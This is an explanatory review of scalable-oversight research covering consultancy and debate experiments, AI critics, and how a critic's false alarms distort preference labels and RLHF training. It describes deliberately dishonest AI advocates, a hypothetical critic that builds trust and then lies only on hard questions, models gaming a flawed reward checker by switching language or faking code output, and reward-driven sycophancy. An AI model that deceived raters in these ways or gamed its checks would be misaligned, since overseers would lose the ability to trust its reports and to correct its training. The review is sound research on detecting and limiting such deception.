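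According to the reanalysis, participants may have succeeded with a simpler strategy of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This improves accuracy as long as people know things that the model doesn't, but that advantage shrinks as models improve. It also gives no protection when the model is wrong about something the person doesn't know. Longer conversations were correlated with errors, but harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the extra questioning need not have caused the errors. The simpler strategy also doesn't explain why assisted participants did better on reading comprehension, a limitation acknowledged in the reanalysis.

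### Labels that annotators see first

People who label data face a similar choice when a model suggests a label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes an effort to relabel ImageNet, a large image collection used to train and test vision models. Trained annotators saw labels from GPT-4o that conflicted with their own on a set of difficult images. In about half of the cases, they either admitted they were wrong or added GPT-4o's label to theirs. Conflicting labels can therefore change many judgements, but this result doesn't show how many of the changes were corrections.

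*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a much smaller test, in which two annotators checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts. When they later labelled texts without seeing the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer. The small fall suggests that the labels had little influence on their judgements, though the annotators had already seen how the model labelled emotions and may have adopted its approach. It is also unclear whether the labels saved time by making checking easier or because the annotators checked less.

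Wang and colleagues (2024) limited the number of labels people had to check. According to *It's Not Just Labeling* (2025), a language model in their system labelled each item and generated an explanation for the label. A separate verifier then picked out the labels most likely to be wrong, and people relabelled those items. Annotators in such a system see more wrong labels than they would in a random sample, which may keep them alert. But if the verifier misses a wrong label, no person will check it.

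### Planted errors in scores for teaching videos

To measure how often raters catch errors, researchers need to know which of the AI's judgements are wrong. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors for this purpose in *EduPanel*. They adapted Wang and colleagues' procedure for 12 experts with teaching experience, who rated 12 teaching videos on a five-point scale for each of ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing.

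The experts first scored every video without AI help. In a second round, they saw an AI judge's score and reasons for each quality, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could change their own score. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some scores were deliberate errors. Each planted score differed from the AI's original score by at least two points. The researchers started with 34 planted errors and discarded eight as unsuitable, for example because an expert would have needed knowledge from outside the video to spot them.

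That left 26. An expert counted as having caught an error if they rated their agreement with the planted score at 1 or 2. By this measure, experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the AI's correct scores, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Larger errors were easier to catch, but experts still disputed only 55% of the planted scores that were four points off, the maximum on this scale.

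In *EduPanel*, experts caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. *EduPanel* calls the wrongly harsh scores "false negatives" because the AI wrongly gave a negative judgement. In tests of critics, that term normally means a missed flaw, and a wrongly harsh score would be a false alarm.

False alarms could plausibly be harder to catch than excessive praise. An expert can refute excessive praise by pointing to one clear fault, but may have to check the whole video to refute a criticism. The evidence for a difference is thin, however. There were only 9 generous errors and 17 harsh ones, so a few unusually subtle harsh scores could have produced the difference.

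Experts scored the videos before seeing the AI's scores, and they rarely changed their ratings afterwards. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised errors without changing their ratings. But an expert who rejected a wrong AI score had no reason to change their own, so keeping it was a way of resisting the error.

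Experts kept their own score in 79% of cases with a planted error but disputed the error in only 44%. So in at least 35% of cases, they kept their score without clearly disagreeing with the AI's. Some may have had doubts and chosen the middle of the agreement scale. Others may not have noticed the error and seen no need to revise their score. Reluctance to revise scores could also have kept experts from accepting good corrections.

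The paper is less clear about how often the planted errors misled experts who revised their ratings. It reports a "misdirection rate" of 17%, meaning revisions that moved towards the planted score and away from the right one. It describes this as a share of revised ratings, which would be about 11 of roughly 66 revisions. But it compares the figure with a rate calculated over all ratings. If the 17% is also a share of all ratings, about 53 of the revisions went in the wrong direction, and experts who revised were usually misled.

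The unaltered AI scores seem to have helped. On items without planted errors, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. But the reference came from one researcher who had read the AI's comments, and the improvement was smaller (0.05 to 0.10 points) when Dong and colleagues used only the experts' blind scores as the reference. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice, because no group scored the videos twice without AI.

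The experts also agreed more with each other after seeing the AI's scores, which Dong and colleagues treat as further evidence that the AI helped them judge consistently. It did, but greater consistency doesn't show that their judgments were more accurate. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in general, annotators can agree perfectly while sharing the same misconception.

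In a video about meiosis, a form of cell division, the narration placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI correctly pointed this out after all 12 experts had accepted the explanation in the first round, one of them commenting that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. If the AI had invented a similar error in a correct video, that expert could not have refuted it without looking it up. The planted errors excluded cases like this, so the 44% catch rate may be too high for specialised subjects.

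The low rate of revision may also be specific to this procedure. An *EduPanel* expert who did nothing kept their own score, so an error they didn't notice often had no effect. In CriticGPT's pre-filled reviews, an unnoticed false claim stayed in the review. Raters who read a critique before forming an opinion also have no earlier judgement to keep, so they probably depend much more on noticing that the critique is wrong.

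## Experiments with deliberately dishonest assistants

The assistants in the experiments described so far were meant to be right. To study deliberate deception, researchers usually tell an assistant to defend an answer they know is wrong, then record how often a judge believes it. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and has much the same job as a rater. Most of these experiments use consultancy, the set-up from the first section.

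### How consultancy works

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a point of comparison for debate, in which two assistants argue for opposite answers. Their version works as follows:

1. The judge reads a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, one of them right. The judge can't read the story, and states how likely each answer seems.
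2. Chance decides which answer the consultant has to defend. The consultant can read the whole story.
3. The consultant writes up to 1,500 characters, of which up to 500 can be quotations. The interface highlights these so that the judge knows they are genuine.
4. The judge replies with questions or comments, updates the probabilities, and either continues at a small cost to their score or stops.
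5. The judge's last probabilities count as the decision.

Because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, judges gain nothing by simply trusting it. Their expected accuracy is

> ½ × share of right answers they accept + ½ × share of wrong answers they reject

A judge who always agrees accepts every right answer and rejects no wrong ones, which gives 50% accuracy. A judge who agrees at random 80% of the time also gets 50%. Accuracy above 50% has to come from what the judge already knew or from distinguishing honest arguments from dishonest ones. In the studies by Recchia and colleagues, by contrast, copying the AI was a good strategy because the AI was usually right.

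Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge. That person usually has better odds than the judge, though, because most models are right more than half the time.

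### Skilled and unskilled liars

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to act as both advocates and judges. After questioning a human consultant, judges chose the right answer 74% of the time. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones.

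GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. The researchers suggest that judges could spot GPT-4's clumsy lies, but when they found no lie, they could still doubt that it was honest.

The lies seem to have harmed judges' calibration more than their accuracy. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 each time they chose to continue. A judge who answered 50% without continuing would score −1, while one who gave the right answer only a 5% chance would score about −4.3. With human consultants, the average was −1.24. The penalty for continuing lowered this average by at most about 0.2, so confident mistakes must have cancelled out nearly everything judges gained from their right answers.

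Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong judgements in human consultancies, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than debaters did, and every highlighted quotation was genuine, but a consultant can still mislead a judge by choosing which quotations to show.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with newer models and questions from the same collection. To make a consultant more persuasive, they had it write several arguments, and another model that couldn't see the story picked the most convincing one. When GPT-4-Turbo chose from 16 arguments, human judges were right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%.

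| Experiment | Judges | Assistants | No assistant | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | about 50% (guessing) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In every row, judges did better with a consultant who lied half the time than with no help. When the consultant was a dishonest human, judges were still right 60% of the time, although most had started close to 50–50. On average, the lies did not leave them worse off than guessing. But the judges expected a lie half the time and knew almost nothing about the question beforehand. A dishonest critic could do more harm to a rater who starts with a sound judgement and trusts the critic.

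Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Picking the most convincing of many arguments helped consultants who defended wrong answers more than those who defended right ones. The researchers suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for right answers and bad at arguing for wrong ones, so their arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve.

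Asking an AI judge several times and taking the majority verdict slightly lowered accuracy in consultancy but raised it by about 4 percentage points in debate. In consultancy, every vote depended on the same one-sided argument, so the votes probably shared many of their errors.

The link that Khan and colleagues found between persuasive consultants and worse judgements may not hold for short exchanges. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a consultant to convince the judge in a single turn. Judges were slightly more accurate when the consultant was better at this, though the trend could be due to chance. A written critique is usually a single turn too, so more persuasive critics may not lead to worse judgements either.

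### What an opposing advocate adds

The first experiments of this kind gave judges arguments for both sides and found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for right and wrong answers. The writers earned a bonus of 10 cents for each judge they persuaded of a right answer and 50 cents for each they persuaded of a wrong one. The judges, who were crowdworkers, had 90 seconds to choose between two answers with the story in front of them. Short excerpts from the story made them more accurate, but adding the writers' arguments didn't improve accuracy further. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

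*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, the team's second study from the same year, added a round of rebuttals because the writers in the first study had argued without replying to each other. Judges had up to five minutes per judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and excerpts, 72.8% with the opening arguments as well, and 72.2% after also reading the rebuttals. These differences could be due to chance. When the researchers rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments made almost no difference to how often they were wrong.

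Judges in both studies could check the story themselves, so they needed an advocate less. By contrast, judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues depended on the advocates for every line of the story, and their accuracy was 10 percentage points higher in debate than in consultancy. Debates were also about a third shorter. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers introduced consultancy partway through the project and the participants changed over time, but Khan and colleagues found the same gap with human judges.

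An honest opponent can quote the passage that a dishonest advocate left out. In 46% of the cases where judges of human debates chose the wrong answer, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Better debaters should do this less often. This fits another result from Khan and colleagues, whose AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, the opposite of what happened in consultancy. When GPT-4 argued both sides in 2023, having an opponent made no significant difference, perhaps because GPT-4 quoted little new evidence and rarely engaged with the other side's points.

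An opponent gives the judge a second argument and can also reply to the first. Arnesen and colleagues separated the two effects with "double consultancy", in which the judge sees arguments for both answers but the advocates don't respond to each other. An AI judge's accuracy was:

| Questions | One consultant | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

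On the easier questions, almost all of the 9-point gain from debate came from seeing both sides. On the harder ones, replies seem to have added nearly 4 points. A second, independent argument may therefore be enough to expose a simple lie, but replies may be needed to expose a subtle one.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these results extend beyond reading comprehension, using nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and questions about images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the advocate, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, it usually did about as well answering alone as it did with a debate, and the weakest judge did better alone.

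Some judges could not use a good rebuttal. The researchers examined 12 debates about logic problems in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

People may benefit more from debate than weak models do, which is the main finding of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Results with AI judges may therefore understate how much an opposing debater would help a human rater.

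Raters also bring their own opinions, unlike judges who answer questions about a story they have not read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed claims, including claims about COVID-19. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate, which was again more accurate than consultancy. An opponent therefore seems useful even when judges may already have a view.

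### Assistants that choose their own side

A real assistant normally chooses which answer to defend. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed training the assistant both to choose an answer and to argue for it. Its reward is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. After training, the developer uses whichever answer the assistant picks.

This can work even if the assistant wants to deceive, as long as the truth is easier to defend. The table shows three hypothetical questions. The first two columns give the probability the judge would assign to each answer after hearing the assistant's best argument for it. The judge accepts any answer above 50%.

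| Best case for the right answer | Best case for the wrong answer | Assigned consultancy is right | Open consultancy is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | Always | Always |
| 80% | 60% | Half the time | Always |
| 60% | 80% | Half the time | Never |

On the second question, the judge would accept either answer, so assigned consultancy does no better than chance, but the trained assistant still defends the truth because it earns more reward that way. On the third question, training makes the assistant defend the wrong answer. Roger replies that a developer who knew they were in this situation should guess at random instead of consulting an AI.

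The argument depends on training the assistant to be as convincing as possible. Without that training, a deceptive assistant could, without penalty, choose the wrong answer and defend it less convincingly than it could have defended the right one. Roger therefore regards open consultancy as a strong baseline for debate only when the assistant has learned what convinces the judge.

Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 debate experiments, objected that non-experts may not find the truth more convincing when they see only one side. He said he could write plausible arguments both for and against the claim that the square root of 3 is rational, and a judge in consultancy, who sees only one argument, might accept either. In a debate, the judge would have to compare them. Roger pointed to Khan's data, in which consultants who defended correct answers were more convincing even after optimisation. But their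 advantage shrank as the consultants improved, so it may not hold for more capable models.

A researcher who had worked on the consultancy experiments also replied to Roger, explaining that the even odds were only meant to make methods comparable. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, so the score doesn't measure the judge's ability to catch the model's errors.

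Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy without training the assistant. They reused consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini gave when asked directly. That answer was right for 88% of questions with a source text, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. The weaker judges were about equally convinced whether Gemini's choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against Gemini, these judges were somewhat less accurate if Gemini's choice was right and much more accurate if it was wrong.

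In a comment on the Alignment Forum version of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger noted that the experiment didn't show whether honesty would still be the best strategy for an assistant trained to convince. The experiment does show the danger of rewarding an untrained assistant for its judge's approval. If right and wrong answers convince the judge equally, the reward reinforces both.

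### Measuring the reward for honesty

Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, object to comparing oversight methods by judges' accuracy. Current models are already fairly truthful, so a weak judge who blindly trusts a strong model can be more accurate than a judge using any oversight method. Assigned consultancy avoids this by making the model lie half the time, but the judge's measured accuracy then depends on how often consultants are assumed to lie. Open consultancy makes a different assumption about this and gives a different accuracy for the same judge.

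They propose measuring the agent score difference instead, which is how much more reward the assistant gets for defending the right answer than for defending the wrong one. Suppose the reward is the probability that the judge assigns to the answer the assistant defends. If an argument for the right answer raises that probability to 80%, and one for the wrong answer raises it to 65%, the difference is 15 percentage points. A negative difference would mean that the assistant gets more reward for lying.

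The metric could apply to critics too. A developer could compare the reward a critic gets for reporting a real flaw with the reward it gets for inventing one or for staying silent about a real one. But an average difference can hide the cases where lying earns more. If honesty earned more reward on 95% of answers and lying earned more on the other 5%, a critic trained on that reward could learn to lie on just that 5%.

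### Deceptive explanations and persuasive models

A dishonest assistant can convince people with a short explanation, without the several rounds a consultant has to convince a judge. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry et al., 2024), 1,192 participants rated their belief in news headlines before and after reading output from GPT-3. The researchers had the model complete sentences that began "This is false because" or "This is true because", so that it would give reasons against true headlines and in favour of false ones. Some participants saw a wrong classification without an explanation, which allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the classification.

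In this study, deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in false headlines. The participants' task was similar to that of a rater with a critic. An explanation of why a true headline is false is like a critic's false alarm with reasons given, and an explanation defending a false headline is like a critic's approval of a flawed answer. But participants were rating news headlines, about which many may have had no firm view, and a rater can often inspect the answer more closely.

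The finding seems hard to reconcile with GPT-4's poor performance as a dishonest consultant, since GPT-3 is an older and weaker model. The different formats may explain this. GPT-4's judges knew that it would lie half the time and could question it for several rounds, whereas GPT-3 only had to finish a sentence that already committed it to a conclusion. Raters who read a single written critique are in a situation closer to the GPT-3 experiment.

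Current models are much more persuasive than either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. This was true even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses, and it remained true after they had practised against the AI that had beaten them.

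The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. Coached experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. This suggests that long critiques with many claims would be especially persuasive. A length limit might help, though a short critique could still contain a false claim that the rater can't check.

The study measured persuasion in general, not how well people resist false claims, and participants weren't paid to judge an answer's accuracy, so it doesn't show how often a deceptive critic would fool raters. Given its results, though, GPT-4's clumsiness in 2023 is a poor reason to expect current models to lie badly if they tried.

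### From an assigned liar to a deceptive critic

Researchers can tell a model to lie, but they can't be sure it will lie as well as it can. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when assigned a wrong answer to defend. They reduced the problem by using the most plausible wrong answers and rewriting the prompts. Kenton and colleagues warn that training for honesty may also have hampered their dishonest advocates. Success rates from prompted models could therefore be too low. The human consultants in the 2023 experiment are probably a better guide to a motivated liar, and they fooled judges 40% of the time.

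Consultancy judges are also more suspicious than most raters would be, with good reason. Suppose a rater notices a sign, such as a vague answer, that is five times as common in false critiques as in true ones. If half of all critiques are false, a critique with this sign has an 83% chance of being false. If only 2% are false, the chance is about 9%, and a sensible rater would still believe the critique. A critic that rarely lies is therefore harder to catch, even if its lies are no more convincing.

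Such a critic could also choose which questions to lie on, whereas in consultancy the lies fall at random across easy and hard questions. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that this choice matters. Judges did worse against wrong answers Gemini had chosen itself than against those the researchers had assigned. The team suspects that Gemini's own errors fell on harder questions. Those errors were presumably honest, but a critic that lied only on hard questions would have the same advantage.

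A critic's task is also different: a dishonest consultant has to defend the wrong answer with a story that stays consistent under questioning, while a critic can discredit a correct answer with one believable objection, like the invented off-by-one error described earlier. A critic can also deceive by not mentioning a flaw, which experiments that require the assistant to argue only partly capture. When a rater compares two answers, attacking one amounts to defending the other, so consultancy is a closer model of preference labels than of scores for single answers.

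In other ways, the critic's position is weaker, because the rater can see the answer and may be able to test the code or open the source, whereas a consultancy judge sees only what the advocates choose to quote. But many answers come without a trusted source. When Khan and colleagues gave AI judges the arguments without the verified quotations, the judges became less accurate in both consultancy and debate. They were much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so persuasive text helped the dishonest side even when the evidence beside it was genuine.

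None of these experiments gave judges an assistant that was nearly always honest and chose when to lie. To test such an assistant, researchers could let a critic build up a good record with raters, then allow it to replace a few true critiques with false ones of its own choosing. They would need a large sample because, if 2% of critiques were false, 1,000 critiques would include only about 20 lies. If raters caught about half of them, the estimated catch rate would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

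## How false alarms distort preference labels and the trained policy

In the experiments with dishonest assistants, a misled judge's mistake affected only one question, but in RLHF a misled rater's mistake becomes training data. Suppose the policy has written both `window_sums`, the correct Python function from the first section, and a broken version that leaves out the final sum. The rater believes the critic's invented off-by-one error and prefers the broken version. The preference label records which function won but not why, so the reward model trains on it as if the broken function were better.

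### From one label to the policy

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a number, its reward, and assumes that the difference between two rewards determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

> log-odds of preferring A to B = reward of A − reward of B

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. If raters prefer A 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are 2.20, and if raters are evenly split, the log-odds are 0.

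Each label raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability the reward model had given the opposite result. If the reward model gives the correct function a 90% chance of winning, a label that agrees has a weight of 0.1 and a label that contradicts it has a weight of 0.9, so one accepted false alarm undoes nine correct labels. This weighting is appropriate if raters really prefer the other function one time in ten, because the steps then balance at 90%. Extra wrong labels lower the win rate at which the steps balance.

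The developer then trains the policy to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for the ideal result of this training. It implies that

> new odds of writing A rather than B = old odds × e^(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

where β measures how hard training pushes for reward. Real training only approximates this result.

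A single wrong label among thousands hardly changes the rewards. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and, above all, on which answers they concern.

### Scattered errors

Suppose that without false alarms, a sound answer would win 90% of its comparisons with a flawed one. Then 10% of labels flip at random. The sound answer now wins if it should have won and the label stayed the same, or if it should have lost and the label flipped:

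> 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.52, but the sound answer keeps the higher reward. In general, if a share ε of labels flips, the distance between the win rate and 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The ranking therefore stays the same as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. False alarms have much the same effect if they are equally likely to occur on either answer, because they hurt the better answer about as often as they help it.

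### Errors tied to a feature

Now suppose that raters accept false alarms only about sound answers with a particular feature. The critic might object to recursion, a programming method in which a function calls itself. If a sound recursive answer would otherwise win a share *p* of its comparisons, and an accepted false alarm makes it lose in a share *q* of cases, then

> win rate = *p* × (1 − *q*)

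With *p* at 90%, the ranking reverses once *q* exceeds 44%. Answers with a smaller advantage are much easier to overturn:

| Win rate without false alarms | Rate of accepted false alarms that reverses the ranking |
|---|---|
| 99% | above 49% |
| 90% | above 44% |
| 60% | above 17% |
| 55% | above 9% |
| 50% | any |

The two kinds of error affect the trained policy very differently. The next table shows how often the policy writes the sound answer after training, assuming it wrote the sound and flawed answers equally often before.

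| Labels | Sound answer's win rate | After weak training (β = 1) | After stronger training (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false alarms | 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10% random flips | 82% | 82% | 99.0% |
| False alarms about the feature, *q* = 60% | 36% | 36% | 15% |

Stronger training almost removes the effect of the random label flips, because the policy can still improve as long as responses are ranked correctly. If the ranking is reversed, stronger training makes the policy worse.

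The average error rate can hide this. If recursive answers of this kind appear in a tenth of all comparisons, a *q* of 60% turns 54% of those labels from right to wrong, but only 5.4% of all labels. A developer who checked a random sample of labels would find fewer extra errors than in the dataset with random flips, even though the random flips do far less damage.

Whether a feature is rewarded overall depends on comparisons between answers that have it and answers that don't. Shapira and colleagues derive this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the result holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. When the Bradley–Terry model fits raters' preferences exactly, the average reward gap between the two groups equals the average log-odds across these pairs. Because log-odds change quickly near 0% and 100%, a few lopsided losses can outweigh many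 narrow wins. Suppose recursive answers win 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings and 1% of the time in the tenth. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.09, so weak training makes recursion slightly less common. A critic that is reasonable about most recursive answers but always condemns one type could have this effect.

### What the policy learns to avoid

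False alarms affect unusual but correct methods the most, because these often compete with conventional methods that are just as good. In such a match, the unusual method wins half of its comparisons when there are no false alarms and 40% when *q* is 20%. With β at 5, a policy that initially used both methods equally often would end up using the unusual one about 12% of the time. Accuracy tests would not reveal the change, because the conventional answers are also correct, but it would matter on a later problem that only the unusual method solves well.

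The policy can also learn to add unnecessary optimisation and hedging. Some code reviewers described earlier rejected correct code for being slow when the task set no speed requirement. If raters accept such objections, training can reward the policy for writing complicated, optimised code for simple tasks. A critic that labels plain statements overconfident can encourage hedging in the same way.

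Even a critic with no bias toward hedging can encourage it, because false alarms scattered across claims add up to a penalty on making specific claims. Suppose each claim in an answer has an independent 3% chance of attracting a false alarm that the rater accepts. An answer with ten claims then has a 26% chance of attracting at least one, compared with 9% for an answer with three. If the answers are otherwise equally good, and one with an accepted false alarm loses to one without, the ten-claim answer wins only about 41% of the time.

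A model can learn to avoid an automatic checker's wrong rejections. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, Qwen and OLMo, to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker that rewarded correct answers but had errors deliberately built in. When the checker rejected correct answers containing a common marker for displayed formulas, the models stopped using the marker and eventually scored about as well as with a perfect checker. In a more extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector misclassify them.

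The models' arithmetic improved in both cases, although more slowly than with a perfect checker. Wrong rejections seem to have done little harm here, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers note that training on a subject would be useless if the checker rejected every answer in it. In these experiments, a wrong rejection also never gave a wrong answer credit for being right. A preference label ranks one answer above another, so a false alarm about a sound answer can directly reward a flawed one.

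Rewarding wrong answers did much more damage in the same study. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", one model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the models improved but levelled off below their normal accuracy. They could write "Certainly" and still reason soundly, whereas the fake code replaced the reasoning. The effect of a critic's bias may similarly depend on whether the behaviour it fails to criticise is compatible with a good answer.

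### Reward models can exaggerate a bias

A pattern in the labels can become stronger or weaker in the reward model trained on them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared pairs of answers that differed in a single surface feature, such as verbosity. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper attributes this to an imbalance in the training data, where preferred and rejected answers had these features at different rates. A critic that regularly objects to a feature would create such an imbalance.

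Shapira and colleagues tested how reward affects behaviour. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a policy write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made agreement more common on questions where the reward favoured it and less common on the others.

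This supports the prediction that optimising harder for reward amplifies whatever the reward model scores highly. But the researchers tested it by selecting among finished responses, not by training a policy. They also used existing reward models, so they could not show that the bias came from the raters.

### Why more raters and more labels do not help

Suppose five raters judge each comparison and the developer records the majority's choice. With 10% random flips, each rater prefers the sound answer 82% of the time, and if their choices are independent, the majority does so about 96% of the time. Now suppose the critic objects to every recursive answer and each rater independently accepts the objection 60% of the time. Each rater then prefers the sound answer 36% of the time, and the majority does so only 25% of the time.

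If raters accepted the false alarm less than 44% of the time, a majority vote would help the sound answer against the flawed one. Majority voting would still hurt an unusual method competing with an equally good one. If raters accepted the false alarm 20% of the time, the unusual method would win 40% of individual votes but only 32% of majority votes.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem either, because the extra labels make the wrong ranking look more certain. If the measured win rate is 36%, the margin of error falls from about 9 percentage points with 100 labels to about 1 point with 10,000.

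With random errors, more labels do help. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the best policy and one trained with their noise-resistant version of DPO is of the order of

> 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε) × √(*d* ÷ *n*)

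where *d* is the number of parameters in the policy and *n* the number of labels. To make up for random flips, a developer therefore needs about 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels flip and 25 times as many when 40% do. No number of extra labels makes up for a critic that has reversed the ranking.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same distinction for raters whose judgement changes under stress. It adds that if raters' errors are correlated, each additional rater contributes less new information. The paper hypothesizes that stress shifts preferences but has no data on this. Its statistical argument still applies to any common cause of error, and a critic that shows all raters the same false claim is a more direct common cause than their working conditions.

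Checks based on agreement between raters can make this worse, because a rater who tests the shared false alarm and rejects it looks like the outlier.

Replacing some of the raters with AI judges may not add much independence. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. The critic can also share the raters' biases. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on data from the same pool of people it later assisted, so if those people often objected to something harmless, the critic could have learned the objection and repeated it to them as advice.

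### Experiments with wrong labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong labels affect the trained policy. They cite estimates that 20–40% of the preference pairs used to train language models are mislabeled. To control the error rate, they treated a large reward model's choices as correct and then corrupted some of them. They used DPO to train a smaller model on these labels, for summaries and for dialogue, and had the reward model compare the smaller model's answers from before and after this training.

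The trained policy still won more than half of these comparisons when 45% of labels were wrong. Below a 30% error rate, 10 more percentage points of wrong labels lowered its win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With entirely random labels, training made the policy worse.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise: random flips, flips that were more common when two answers were close in quality, and choices based on a slightly wrong score for each answer. All three did similar damage at the same noise rate, so they concluded that the type of noise didn't matter, only the rate. But none of the three favoured or penalised a particular feature of the answers. The wrong scores came from random errors added separately to each answer, so they hurt long and short answers equally often, and likewise recursive and non-recursive ones.

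Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random flips with flips that depended on a feature. They trained a language model on Anthropic's HH dataset, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. In one condition they flipped labels at random, and in the other they flipped them according to the length of the answers, to create a preference for shorter ones. They then measured how often the trained model ranked the two answers in a test pair correctly, where guessing would give 50%. With DPO, the results were:

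| Labels | Test pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
| 10% flipped at random | 62.3% |
| 10% flipped according to length | 51.7% |

At the same flip rate, random errors lowered the model's score by 1 point, while length-related errors lowered it by 11.6 points, nearly everything the model had learned. A critic that persuades raters to reject long answers could produce such length-related errors. The experiment most closely matches the calculations above, but it covers one small model and one feature, and it measured rankings rather than the quality of new answers.

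Some systematic errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and found that a systematic shift in the ratings, such as a consistently harsh or generous rater would produce, hardly affected the models' scores on two benchmarks. A critic that lowered the ratings of all answers equally would likewise leave the preferences intact. In the same study, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random to 75.7% when half were and 53.2% when all were.

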